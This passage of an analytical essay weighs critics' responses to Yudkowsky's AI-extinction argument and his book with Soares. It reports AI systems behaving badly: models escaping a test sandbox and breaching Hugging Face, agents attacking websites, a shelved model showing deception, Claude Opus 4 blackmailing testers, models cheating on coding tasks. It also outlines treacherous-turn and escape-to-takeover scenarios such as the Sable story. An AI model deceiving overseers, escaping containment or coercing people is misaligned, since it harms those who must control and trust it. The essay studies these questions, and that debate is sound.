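Bailey and Thierer assumed, without giving a reason, that people could correct problems as they arose. Hanson and Shermer argued that progress in AI, like most progress, would come in small steps, so people would meet small failures first.

Shermer calls this "protopia", the technology writer Kevin Kelly's term for a world that gets very slightly better each year, as opposed to a utopia or a catastrophe. His example is the car, which since the 1950s has acquired seat belts, air bags, anti-lock brakes and dozens of other improvements one at a time. He expected AI to follow the same path. Bostrom had warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough not to. Shermer replied that there would be warning signs and that people would have time to intervene.

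But an AI that is waiting for its chance has a reason to hide the warning signs, as Yudkowsky had argued in *AGI Ruin*. A car with bad brakes does not hide the problem during inspections.

Gradual progress can also lead to a sudden failure. A river may rise an inch an hour, but the town stays dry until the water tops the levee. Hanson's worst cases resemble military coups, or managers stealing from a firm's owners, which he thought usually leave the rest of the world unharmed. That is true of coups because the rest of the world is stronger than the army involved. His argument about premise 4 therefore depends on his being right about premise 3.

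Yudkowsky's estimate of 30 years for the safety work drew much less attention. None of these writers seems to have offered a different estimate, although his was the least well supported number in the essay.

### Did anyone have an adequate plan?

The fifth premise was that no laboratory had an adequate plan and that none could stop the race by stopping alone. Almost no one disputed either claim. Yudkowsky made a mistake about DeepMind that critics could have caught by looking up the company's outline, but they do not seem to have done so.

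Hanson replied that the industry doesn't need a special plan, because competition and law already push companies to make AIs that behave. He suggested that governments might extend liability law and require insurance if failures could hurt outsiders more than the companies. This is sensible for an AI that crashes a stock exchange, but liability works by making a company pay, and nobody can sue after an extinction. Even for a smaller disaster, a company can't lose more than it owns. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality, and Yudkowsky's account of the industry describes an extreme case.

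Several critics, including Strom and Ferguson, accepted that the companies were racing and concluded that a ban was hopeless. Ferguson also reported a version of this argument from inside the industry. His friend Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, had used AI to help write a book in defense of AI. As Ferguson understood him, Hoffman wanted the public to trust people like himself, because if governments restrained them, the "bad guys" would build the technology instead. Yudkowsky had already given this reasoning as the reason nobody stops.

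Cowen (2023), in *Sam Altman's Ouster and the AI Safety Debate*, went further and started from the premise that AI can't be stopped. He thought it was a mistake to begin by asking for someone's probability of doom, and that a better question was "We're not going to stop AI, so what should we do?" His answer was to make it safer. That is hard to fault as practical advice to an engineer, but it doesn't answer someone who is asking governments to stop AI, because it assumes they won't.

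### Cowen's net risk

Bloomberg published Cowen's column on 18 November 2023, the day after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and it opens with the dismissal. Cowen noted on his blog, in *My summary views on AI existential risk*, that he had written it beforehand. In the full text, which Advisor Perspectives (2023) reprinted, he writes that AI is no more dangerous than the many other existential risks people face, such as supervolcanoes, asteroids and nuclear war.

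He then argues that AI will probably lower the total, because humanity needs better science to deal with the dangers it already has, and AI can improve science. AI might help terrorists make a bioweapon, he says, but the internet already helps them, and AI could also help develop the cure. He adds that a hostile power might get very capable AI before the United States. He admits that nobody can scientifically measure whether the total goes up or down, and chooses "a world with more intelligence and science rather than less."

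Cowen was right that only the total risk matters and that a ban would leave some dangers unsolved. AI lowers the total if it removes more risk than it adds. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord roughly estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, 1 in 10,000 from a supervolcano and 1 in a million from an asteroid or comet. If AI eliminated these three dangers, which were Cowen's examples, it would remove about 0.11 percentage points of risk and could add no more than that without making the world more dangerous. Engineered pandemics, which Ord put at 1 in 30, strengthen Cowen's case much more. If AI eliminated those too, it could pose a risk of up to 3.4 percent without raising the total.

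Ord's own guess for AI was 1 in 10. All of these figures are guesses, and Cowen was also counting disasters that would wreck civilization without killing everyone, which gives AI more to prevent. Even so, his conclusion requires the risk from AI to be small already. Yudkowsky thinks AI would kill everyone before it could deflect an asteroid. Cowen's calculation assumes that the five premises are wrong, so it can't be used to refute them.

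Cowen made two other points about evidence. The first was that the pessimists had no large body of peer-reviewed research behind them, as there is for climate change, and that in another context people might call their case pseudoscience. Some such research did exist. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues presented a proof at a leading machine-learning conference that, in certain simplified mathematical worlds, most goals give an ideal agent reason to keep its options open, which is part of the instrumental convergence thesis. But the proof was about ideal agents rather than trained neural networks, and nothing in the literature came close to showing that everyone would die. Cowen had the stronger argument on this point, though nobody had produced comparable research showing that superhuman AI would be safe either.

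Cowen also argued that market prices showed no sign of doom. If AI were going to end the world, he reasoned, there would probably be a period beforehand when someone could profit by betting against stocks, and seasoned traders weren't making that bet. The pessimists he asked had almost never adjusted their own investments. But in the disaster Yudkowsky described, everyone dies at about the same moment without warning, so no one could collect on the bet. Prices might be evidence of what investors believe about a coming panic, but they are weaker evidence about a danger that would make all portfolios equally worthless, and investors have no special knowledge of whether alignment works.

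The table sets these writers against the five premises. A dash means that the writer did not take the premise up.

| Writer | 1. Could build it unnoticed | 2. Can't make it care | 3. It would win | 4. Only one try | 5. No plan, and a race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strom | – | – | Grants it may be true | Quotes it, no reply | Accepts the race |
| Solana | – | Largely accepts | Dismisses the mechanism | – | – |
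| Thierer | – | – | – | Assumes problems can be fixed later | – |
| Ferguson | – | – | Substitutes another danger | – | Accepts the race |
| Hanson | Argues against | Argues against | Argues against | Argues against | Argues against |
| Bailey | – | – | – | Relies on trial and error | – |
| Lazar and colleagues | Suggest it is far off | – | – | – | – |
| Cowen | – | Optimistic, no argument | – | – | Accepts the race |
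| Smith, before the essay | – | – | Argues against, for chatbots only | – | – |
| Shermer, 2024 | – | Argues against | Argues against | Argues against | – |

### Did the essay give critics enough to answer?

Some readers in Yudkowsky's own online community thought the essay did not adequately argue for its technical premises. Within days, one pointed out that he had mentioned neither orthogonality nor instrumental convergence, and that he had given only one example of how an AI might kill people and no compelling reason why it would. That reader found it hard to blame anyone the essay failed to convince.

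The excuse is reasonable for Strom, who was apparently trying to work the problem out from the essay alone, and for Ferguson, who noticed that the machine needed a motive and supplied one. It doesn't help Hanson, who had known the argument for fifteen years, Shermer, who had read Bostrom and quoted a much older paper of Yudkowsky's, or Solana, who had been writing about the subject for a year.

It also covers only part of the essay. The missing ideas belong mainly to premise 3. The essay stated premises 4 and 5 in full, in language any columnist could follow. Yudkowsky also wrote that the field would have to shut down tomorrow if anyone held it to the engineering standards for a bridge meant to carry a couple of thousand cars. The critics largely ignored this claim about who should bear the burden of proof.

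The critics had a case on the burden of proof. Shermer argued that nobody can prove a future harm won't happen, that demanding such proof alarms people needlessly, and that a pause would delay drugs and treatments. Someone who wants to bomb data centers surely owes the public more evidence than someone who wants to leave things as they are. But a company that sets out to build a superhuman AI is also changing things. It should have to show why it expects the system to be safe, just as an engineer who can't prove a bridge will never fall still has to show the calculations before it opens.

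Yudkowsky had fewer than 2,000 words, too few to establish that a technology nobody has built would kill everyone. But he could have replaced the paragraph about Nadella and Google with one on why a machine with no interest in people would come into conflict with them.

The demand for a shutdown depends on all five premises together, so a columnist can weaken it with one good objection to any of them. Readers can fairly expect the columnist to explain which premise they reject, why, and how much this lowers the risk. The amount matters because a flaw in the argument for extinction might reduce the chance from 90 percent to 20, which is still a serious danger. Hanson met this standard. He said that he expected gradual change, explained why, and put the probability of the foom scenario below one percent.

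Much other commentary fell well short of answering the essay's technical premises. The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It*, a piece on Bostrom from about the same time as Cowen's column, called the risks of superintelligence "purely theoretical and fictional" and a popular "sci-fi trope". Neither description shows that a risk isn't real, since nuclear war was also a theoretical risk in 1944 and novelists had been writing about atomic bombs since before the First World War. In *What the AI 'extinction' warning gets wrong*, Cowen first objected to the word "extinction" in the one-sentence statement, and he expected the statement to produce more backlash than assent. He may have been right about the backlash, but that has no bearing on whether the statement was true.

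### The weak models of 2023

Many of the critics were reassured by AI's limitations. Solana had called it a mirror, Vice had called it a stochastic parrot, and Hanson wrote that AIs were "not powerful enough to cause us harm". These were mostly fair descriptions of GPT-4, but they were always weak reasons to dismiss the essay, because Yudkowsky was worried about GPT-4's successors. By December 2026, those successors have made the descriptions outdated.

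On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, since 1859. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Alpöge had guided the approach, but said that Claude far outpaced him near the end. A system that could only reflect human writing could not have produced this proof, because no human proof existed.

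On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately left a way in. But it had also switched off the models' safeguards, used no active defenders and, through a setup error, given the models more initial access than intended.

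In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, from February 2026, Smith still thinks he was right about the chatbots of early 2023, but says he was wrong to assume that a language model can only talk. Computer code is a language too, and in one respect it is easier to learn, because a machine can check whether the code works. Developers exploited this by having models attempt huge numbers of problems, checking the answers automatically, and reinforcing whatever had led to the right ones. In this way, a system that began by predicting text could learn to do things it had not learned from text.

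Smith now worries about a human terrorist who uses AI to design a hundred viruses and hack the laboratories that could make them. He thinks a robot uprising is still some way off, because machines depend on people for work in the physical world, and he expects a very advanced AI to prefer peaceful coexistence. So he has changed his mind about the mechanism, which was also Solana's objection, but he has not adopted Yudkowsky's view of what a superhuman AI would want.

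The evidence is more relevant to some premises than others. Premise 3 assumes that AI can surpass the best human minds, and the Riemann proof removes one reason to doubt this. But in mathematics a computer can check the answer and there is no opponent, while defeating humanity would require years of planning against people who fight back. The network test is closer to what premise 3 requires, because an AI in a data center has to reach other machines before it can do much else. Reaching them is still only the first step, and nobody was defending the network in this test.

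An incident in July bears on premises 1 and 2. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers, but did not at first know whose model was responsible. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI then said that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them. The system had carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. Pinker had found it absurd that people would give an AI control without testing it first, but this breach happened during testing. However, these models were not superhuman and did little harm. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* lists later attacks by AI agents on a German wiki, a gym's booking site and an Australian government health site. None caused significant damage, though the piece warns against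 counting on that.

The most ambiguous case is GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal described increased deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. This supports premise 2, since one of the best-funded laboratories in the world tried to make a model meet its own alignment standards and failed. It counts somewhat against premise 4, because the company found the fault, nobody died, and it tried again, as Hanson and Shermer had predicted. On premise 5, OpenAI held back a product voluntarily, but it did not stop training, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

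Both sides can claim they expected a year like 2026, so it should not change anyone's mind very much. Suppose you think it equally likely that superhuman AI would be fatal and that researchers would learn to manage it. If that year's alignment failures were 90 percent likely under the first view and 70 percent likely under the second, your estimate of the chance of a fatal outcome should rise from 50 percent to about 56. A larger change would require evidence that one side expected and the other did not.

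The behavior of models under test might provide that kind of evidence. Humanity's survival so far does not, because nobody has yet built the kind of AI Yudkowsky was writing about. If testers keep finding faults in stronger models, and the fixes hold in later ones, then Hanson and Shermer were right about the warning signs. If the faults only become harder to find, a clean test result will mean less with each new model, and a laboratory that gets one will not be able to tell whether the faults are fixed or hidden.

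## Did critics engage more closely when the argument became a book?

Yudkowsky's defenders could blame some of the weak replies of 2023 on the essay, which left out the reasoning that connects an AI's indifference with human extinction. That excuse no longer applied after 16 September 2025, when he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 256-page book with a large online supplement that answers objections. It became a bestseller, and the New York Times and the Washington Post both reviewed it, although their columnists seem not to have written about the essay. Many reviewers now argued about whether superhuman AI would kill people. Others wrote mainly about Yudkowsky, and several still misdescribed what he had said about airstrikes.

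### What the book added

Yudkowsky and Soares first argue that training would give a machine goals of its own. They say that an AI "wants" something if it behaves as though it does, as when a chess program defends its queen because this helps it win. Training rewards success, and a system that keeps trying to get round obstacles succeeds more often than one that gives up. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the national security site Lawfare, quotes their conclusion that if a mind "is being trained to succeed, it is being trained to want."

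They then argue that these wants would not match what the developers intended. Evolution favored people who survived and had children, and a taste for sugar and fat helped with both when food was scarce. The same taste now leads people to eat ice cream and Doritos. Nobody could have predicted that from the rule "survive and reproduce". An AI that developers train to be helpful might come to want something that merely accompanied helpfulness during training.

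Such an AI would not need to hate people to kill them. The Argument's mixed review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, gives examples of how it might kill them as a side effect, by using up the oxygen, producing too much waste heat, or making sure that nobody could build a rival AI. This is roughly the instrumental convergence argument, which the TIME essay did not give its readers.

The book replaces the essay's sentence about emailed DNA with a three-chapter story about an AI called Sable. Sable steals a copy of itself from the company that trained it, gains access to biology laboratories and releases a virus. The virus seems mild but causes cancers, which people then ask AI to cure. Sable eventually builds microscopic factories like the ones in *AGI Ruin*. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as one of many possible routes.

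They also explain in more detail why there is only one try. Engineers test a space probe on Earth, but some faults appear only after launch, when nobody can reach it. In a nuclear reactor, a runaway reaction can happen faster than the operators can respond. In computer security, an attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defenders missed, and a superhuman AI that wanted to escape would already be inside the system it was attacking.

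### From no threshold to eight GPUs

Yudkowsky did not say in TIME how much hardware was too much. He and Soares now propose that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without monitoring. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, a page of the supplement, names the chip, Nvidia's H100, and notes that nine would cost at least $270,000. They do not claim to have calculated the limit. They would rather hamper a few interesting projects than find out by experiment how large a data center can safely be.

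They also want to ban research that would make AI more capable. Otherwise, people could study existing models and find methods efficient enough to work on hardware that inspectors would miss. Ferguson exaggerated in 2023 when he described Yudkowsky's demand as a freeze on AI research and development, but that description would have been nearly right by 2025.

The supplement also answers the worry that governments would hide data centers underground. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that the generators in Cheyenne Mountain, an American military bunker, could power about 10,000 advanced chips by burning roughly a tanker truck of diesel a day. A cluster of 200,000 chips would need 20 trucks a day, which people would notice. This is a good answer for the giant clusters of 2025, but satellites can't spot nine GPUs in a basement, so enforcing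 the lower limit would depend on tracking chips from the factory onward.

The book is more specific than the essay about the use of force. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* quotes a passage in which an international coalition would destroy rogue data centers through "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes". The word "conventional" rules out the reading that caused so much trouble in 2023, that Yudkowsky wanted to attack data centers with nuclear weapons. He and Soares still accept some risk of nuclear war.

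A draft treaty in the supplement sets out the steps that the essay left out. Under Article XII, governments would try sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before using force, except in an emergency. Any attack would have to be necessary and proportionate, and could not serve as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a regime. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop.

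The draft does not solve the legal problem with striking countries that haven't signed it. It relies on the right of self-defense in the UN Charter, which probably doesn't cover a strike on a data center. The signatories promise not to treat one another's strikes as provocations, but the country they bomb has made no such promise. Elsewhere in the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear program in June 2025 as a precedent. That precedent has the same weakness as Osirak, since Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

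MIRI published a longer draft agreement in November 2025. As MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains, the agreement would begin with the United States and China. It raises the hardware threshold to the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 and would be the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. It also bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which is less than a tenth of the number used to train GPT-4.

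| | TIME essay, March 2023 | Book and supplement, September 2025 | MIRI's draft, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Shut down all large GPU clusters | Monitor more than eight H100s | Monitor more than 16 H100-equivalents |
| Training | Falling cap, no starting figure | Halt frontier development | Ban runs above 10²⁴ operations |
| AI research | No general ban | Ban work that advances AI | Restrict or ban work toward superintelligence |
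| Steps before force | Agreements and GPU tracking | Sanctions, visa bans, Security Council | Sanctions, visa bans, Security Council |
| Force | Airstrikes | Cyberattacks, sabotage, conventional airstrikes | Narrow cyber or military operations |

### Did reviewers describe the enforcement correctly?

Reason's hostile review gave one of the most accurate accounts of the plan. Its reviewer reported the limit of eight GPUs, kept the word "conventional", and mentioned the risk of nuclear war, but called the plan "astoundingly casual authoritarianism" that would put the world on a permanent wartime footing. That charge is weaker against the hardware limit than against the research ban. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so the limit of eight would equal roughly 24 to 80 of them, and few households would notice it. The research ban is a much bigger imposition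 because it would forbid scientists to publish what they discover.

Watkins (2025) did worse in the New Statesman review *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, writing that the book had made Yudkowsky respectable by removing his more alarming opinions, with "no talk of nuclear strikes on data centres this time". Yudkowsky had never proposed nuclear strikes on data centers, and had said so two days after the essay came out. Watkins also left out the strikes that the book does propose, so a reader could conclude that Yudkowsky had dropped his proposal to bomb data centers.

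Danyl McLauchlan's fairly sympathetic review for the New Zealand Listener contained a different mistake. McLauchlan (2025), in *Book of the Day*, wrote that Yudkowsky had defended airstrikes on rogue data centers "in a recent New York Times op-ed". The essay had appeared in TIME two and a half years earlier.

In *The end is nigh*, published in The Spectator, Ball (2025) wrote that nuclear powers would "strike militarily any country engaging in such practices", meaning AI research. This description is too broad, because the plan targets facilities and uses force only as a last resort. Ball also raised a serious political objection, that the plan requires the great powers to trust one another. He doubted that China would stand by while the United States attacked North Korea over AI research.

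In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that no government that understood the danger would want to break the ban. They concede that a reckless government might try if it believed it had a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, odds they consider badly mistaken. But in the AI Impacts survey, the median researcher also put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5 percent. The plan works only if governments become much more pessimistic than the typical AI researcher was, and stay that way for decades.

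In *Book Review*, Mowshowitz predicted that this part of the book would draw another round of quips about nuking data centers, and he defended the proposal as ordinary treaty enforcement. He admitted that he too had found the threshold low ("What am I going to do, destroy the world with nine GPUs?"), though he thought the exact number was open to negotiation. He recommended the book but did not endorse its ban, because he was not convinced that it was the only way to survive.

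### The authors' past and their motives

Watkins spent most of his review on Yudkowsky's life, including his childhood, his Harry Potter fan fiction and the death of his younger brother Yehuda in 2004. The passage about Yehuda is the most humane in the review. Watkins concluded that Yudkowsky's real subject had always been death. This may well be true, but it is not evidence that Yudkowsky is wrong about AI. Many cancer researchers chose their field after losing a parent, and that does not count against their findings. Watkins himself wrote that he could not say whether AI would one day kill us all.

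He touched on one possible objection when he doubted that intelligence exists as a single, separate quality. If it doesn't, "smarter than people" might have no clear meaning. But he used the point to mock IQ tests and did not apply it to machines. A machine that could plan, persuade and do research better than people might be dangerous even if those abilities had nothing in common.

In *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Truthdig's reviewer accused Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding what they want. They are transhumanists, who hope technology will take people beyond their biological limits. MIRI wrote in 2024 that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic. Yudkowsky once told an interviewer that he would give up all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that cared about one another and enjoyed life, though he added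 that nobody faces that choice. The reviewer concluded that the two men care about human survival only as a step toward a "posthuman" species.

Readers of the book might reasonably want to know about this because it affects what should happen after a ban, which Yudkowsky and Soares would lift once they thought superhuman AI was safe. But "hiding" is too strong, because Truthdig's evidence consists of published statements. According to The Argument, part of the book also rebuts people who would welcome superior AI replacing humanity.

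The Truthdig review attacks the authors' motives but accepts a surprising amount of their argument. Its reviewer agrees that a superintelligence nobody could control would probably kill everyone, but not that anyone is close to building one. The reviewer is more pessimistic than Yudkowsky on premise 2, doubting that anybody could ever control a system that keeps rewriting itself. The reviewer therefore wants a permanent ban, which is stricter than the authors' policy.

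Truthdig also reported that MIRI does not match its employees' retirement contributions, on the theory that there may be no retirement to save for. This is modest evidence of the sincerity that Solana had doubted in 2023.

### Does a very capable AI have to want anything?

Reason's review objected mainly to the book's definition of intelligence. The reviewer argued that if intelligence means both predicting the world and steering it, then every very intelligent system is dangerous by definition, and Yudkowsky and Soares have assumed what they needed to prove. The ability to predict can exist without the ability to steer. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam without controlling any cars.

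This is a much better objection than any Bailey made in the same magazine in 2023, and some friendlier readers shared it. The Argument's reviewer thought the book barely defended its assumption that nobody can build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly and has no long-term goals. Mowshowitz observed that most people, most of the time, rely on habit and prediction and do very little steering.

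But the danger depends on whether companies will build systems that steer, however the terms are defined. Companies were already trying to build them, because customers will pay more for an assistant that books a flight than for one that describes it. Reason's reviewer replied that the parts of such agents that set goals and make plans were ordinary software that engineers could read. That was doubtful even in 2025, because developers were by then rewarding the models themselves for completing long tasks, which is the kind of training Yudkowsky and Soares had in mind.

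Changing Lanes' *Book Review* had also made this objection, and its author reposted the review with a note about evidence against the objection. Anthropic had asked models to grade transcripts. When it told them that a bad grade would lead to punishment for whoever had produced the transcript, they gave good grades about 74 percent of the time. When it told them that a good grade would lead to punishment, the figure fell to 3 percent. The models were acting to bring about an outcome that nobody had asked for. That outcome was rather kind, though, so the experiment is stronger evidence that AIs come to want things than that they come to want alien things.

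Reason's reviewer then offered markets as a counterexample, arguing that a powerful process that nobody controls need not be a disaster. Markets predict scarcity through prices and steer resources to where people will pay most for them. Nobody designed them or fully understands them, and they have made the world rich.

The comparison is clever but incomplete. Markets roughly serve human wants because humans are the buyers, workers and owners. They have served animals, which have no money, less well. In the 19th century, American hunters supplied city markets with passenger pigeons until a species that had numbered in the billions was gone, although nobody in the trade wanted it to disappear. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that AI would put people in the same position as the pigeons.

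The reviewer also argued that a superintelligence could not control civilization, because no one can know what some complex systems will do without waiting to see. That limits how precisely an AI could plan, but it doesn't show that people would win. The better army usually wins even though its general cannot predict the course of the battle, and people would face the same uncertainty as the AI with less ability to cope with it.

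McLauchlan also mentioned the objection that if technological civilizations tend to produce superintelligences that consume whole stars for energy, we should see parts of the sky going dark, and we don't. This would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky's view if other civilizations were common, but they may be extremely rare, in which case the stars would look the same whether or not he was right.

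### The reply from Mechanize

The most technical reply was *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), written by the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs with AI. They had an obvious interest in the outcome and opened by acknowledging that critics expect their work to destroy the world. Their main complaint was that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables instead of evidence and make no predictions about existing AI that could turn out to be wrong.

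The supplement does list some evidence. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people in tests, another Claude model cheated on programming tasks, and Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares say this is what one would expect if AIs had alien drives. Barnett and colleagues replied that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all too human. They added that such behavior is rare, and that Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss the far more common good behavior as a product of training. They compared this to suspecting a colleague who brings cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone.

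One reason to treat good and bad behavior differently is that developers train models to sound friendly, so we learn more from blackmail that persists despite that training than from politeness the training produced. But if lapses support the theory, a long decline in lapses must weaken it, and Yudkowsky and Soares should say by how much. Barnett and colleagues were right to press them on this.

Even if the lapses are human, the AI could still be dangerous, because its goals only have to differ from ours, not be alien. When the essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader answered that a single human with superhuman abilities would also be very dangerous, because that person's preferences would differ from everyone else's.

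Barnett and colleagues also attacked the analogy with evolution. Natural selection can change only genes, which contain far less information than a brain and nothing of what a person learns in life. It shapes behavior indirectly, by producing a brain that then learns for itself. Gradient descent, the method developers use to train AI models, adjusts every number in the model directly. It is therefore more like a child's learning than like evolution, and upbringing has fairly predictable results. They wrote that someone raised in a culture where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will probably consider it immoral too.

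Medieval Europe was such a culture, and its history is less comforting. The Church condemned interest, but bankers such as the Medici disguised it as profit on foreign exchange, even though some of them seem to have sincerely believed that usury was a sin.

Another reader questioned whether adjusting every number in a model amounts to control. Developers write a fairly simple scoring rule, apply it automatically instead of choosing each adjustment themselves, and see what comes out. The rule would fit easily into a genome, so in that respect developers have no more control than evolution did.

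A third commenter defended Barnett and colleagues by arguing that Yudkowsky deserves no credit for predicting that AIs would cheat, since researchers had known about the problem for decades. In a 1998 experiment, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle earned points for moving toward a goal and lost none for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. The example weakens Yudkowsky's claim to foresight, but it is also awkward for Barnett and colleagues, who wrote that "you do get what you train for", because the researchers trained the program directly and it still didn't learn to ride to the goal.

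### Learning from weaker systems

On premise 4, Barnett and colleagues asked why there should be a sharp line between AI that is too weak to resist control and AI that is strong enough to kill everyone. They wrote that Microsoft is in between, because nobody could easily shut it down but it could not conquer the world. They argued that AIs would pass through a similar stage and that people could correct their faults along the way, as OpenAI had done from GPT-1 to GPT-5. OpenAI's trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra later interrupted that trend.

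Kraus raised the same difficulty more cautiously. He summarized the argument fairly, then said the book had not settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, or what would happen before anyone built one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare earlier tests to testing a spacecraft on Earth before sending it to Mars. Kraus replied that they never make clear why they expect such a clean break between the two conditions. If abilities grow gradually, each generation of AI might help researchers align the next.

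Gradual progress would help, because the last safe system would then closely resemble the first dangerous one. But researchers would still need to know roughly at what point systems became dangerous.

Kraus's most original point was about Sable. In the story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis by the end of its training, yet the company does no real safety testing and intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers. Kraus found it implausible that the world would be so unprepared for such a capable machine. Less than a year later, Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the world looked more as Kraus had expected. OpenAI had held back a model over test results and a British government institute was testing others, though companies were still training stronger models.

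### Which premises got an answer

| Review | 1. Could build it unnoticed | 2. Can't make it care | 3. It would win | 4. Only one try | 5. No plan, and a race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | – | Argues that prediction needs no goals | Argues against | – | – |
| Watkins | – | – | – | – | – |
| Truthdig | – | Accepts, and doubts anyone ever could | Accepts | – | – |
| Ball | – | Calls it unexplained | Calls it unexplained | – | – |
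| The Argument | Calls it the weakest part | Undecided | Accepts | Calls it unproven | Largely accepts |
| Kraus | Expects warning signs | Calls it unproven | Calls it unproven | Doubts a clean break | Suggests AI could help |
| Barnett and colleagues | – | Argue against | – | Argue against | – |

Engagement improved most on premise 2. In 2023 Hanson was almost alone in arguing about it, but two years later reviewers were debating what training does to a model's goals. The essay had contained little on this subject for critics to address. Reviewers also examined premise 4 more closely than Bailey and Thierer had.

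The Argument's reviewer made the strongest case for premise 3, using an analogy to children instead of chess. A five-year-old who has spilled superglue doesn't know which clues will reveal the spill to a parent, and plans to contain a superintelligence would probably look just as naive to it. Yet the reviewer found the idea that a laboratory might accidentally create superintelligence overnight the weakest part of the book. That idea is close to premise 1, and doubting it affects the policy, because a government that expects some warning can prepare a ban without imposing it immediately. The reviewer still thought that no company should be allowed to try to build superintelligence.

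The best replies appeared mostly in outlets whose readers already followed technology or security policy. Reason is the main exception among the magazines that had also covered the essay, and its coverage improved markedly. Length probably explains only part of the change. A reviewer is expected to read the book, whereas a columnist can react to a single sentence about airstrikes. By 2025, reviewers had also spent two years using chatbots and reading about their failures.

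The book left some questions unsettled. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review in a magazine close to the AI safety movement, reported that safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but agree less that it would kill everyone. Critics also gave the length of the ban little scrutiny. Yudkowsky had suggested in TIME that the safety work might take 30 years. In the supplement, he and Soares write that 80 years "might well be enough". They base that figure on the time since the atomic bomb, not on an estimate of how long the research would take.

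## Was the essay used to discredit concern about AI risk in general?

The critics who attacked the book's reasoning were at least arguing with Yudkowsky and Soares. Other writers have used the TIME essay against people who did not write it and often disagree with it. Their reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Yudkowsky fears that AI will kill everyone, and he wants governments to bomb data centers.
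2. Wanting to bomb data centers is mad or dangerous.
3. So people who fear an AI catastrophe are mad or dangerous, and nobody needs to listen to them.

Step 3 is guilt by association, because it means judging everyone who shares some part of Yudkowsky's worry by his proposal for enforcing a ban. *How to Blow Up a Pipeline*, a 2021 book by the Swedish writer Andreas Malm, defends sabotage against the fossil fuel industry, but its publication did not make climate scientists less reliable.

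A similar but fairer argument is that when someone's reasoning leads to a conclusion that seems plainly wrong, there is good reason to recheck the premises. A reader who can't believe that governments should risk nuclear war over a data center may reasonably become more doubtful that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

But this argument works only against people whose premises lead to that conclusion. Yudkowsky's case for airstrikes depends on the five premises and on some political judgments, such as that only force would stop a rogue data center. A reader who opposes the airstrikes can reject those judgments and still fear AI. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent and wants laws on safety testing never shared Yudkowsky's certainty, so objections to the airstrikes have very little bearing on whether that person is right.

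### Warnings from sympathizers

Some people who took AI risk seriously expected the essay to do harm as soon as it appeared. One reader on the fringe of effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good and has funded much of the research on AI risk, wrote that its message would lead to terrorism against GPU clusters or people who work on AI. He thought this would discredit AI safety and possibly effective altruism, and that governments might respond by keeping AI for themselves. He also mistakenly believed that Yudkowsky had called for nuclear strikes, so even people who knew the subject were already misreading the essay.

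Another sympathizer feared that the field would lose credibility with people who cared about alignment but also wanted to use AI to improve the world. Others were less worried. One argued that so many well-known people were now warning about AI that the public would judge each of them separately. Another suggested that an extreme demand might make moderate ones more acceptable, an outcome sociologists call a radical flank effect.

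To find out, one member of the movement sent the essay to four friends outside it. The first found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but favored drastically slowing AI down because experts took the danger seriously. The second thought the essay was overwrought and noticed gaps in the argument, but still wanted safeguards. These are only two reactions, and friends tend to be polite, but neither friend dismissed the whole subject because of how Yudkowsky wrote about it.

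### Marc Andreessen's list of demands

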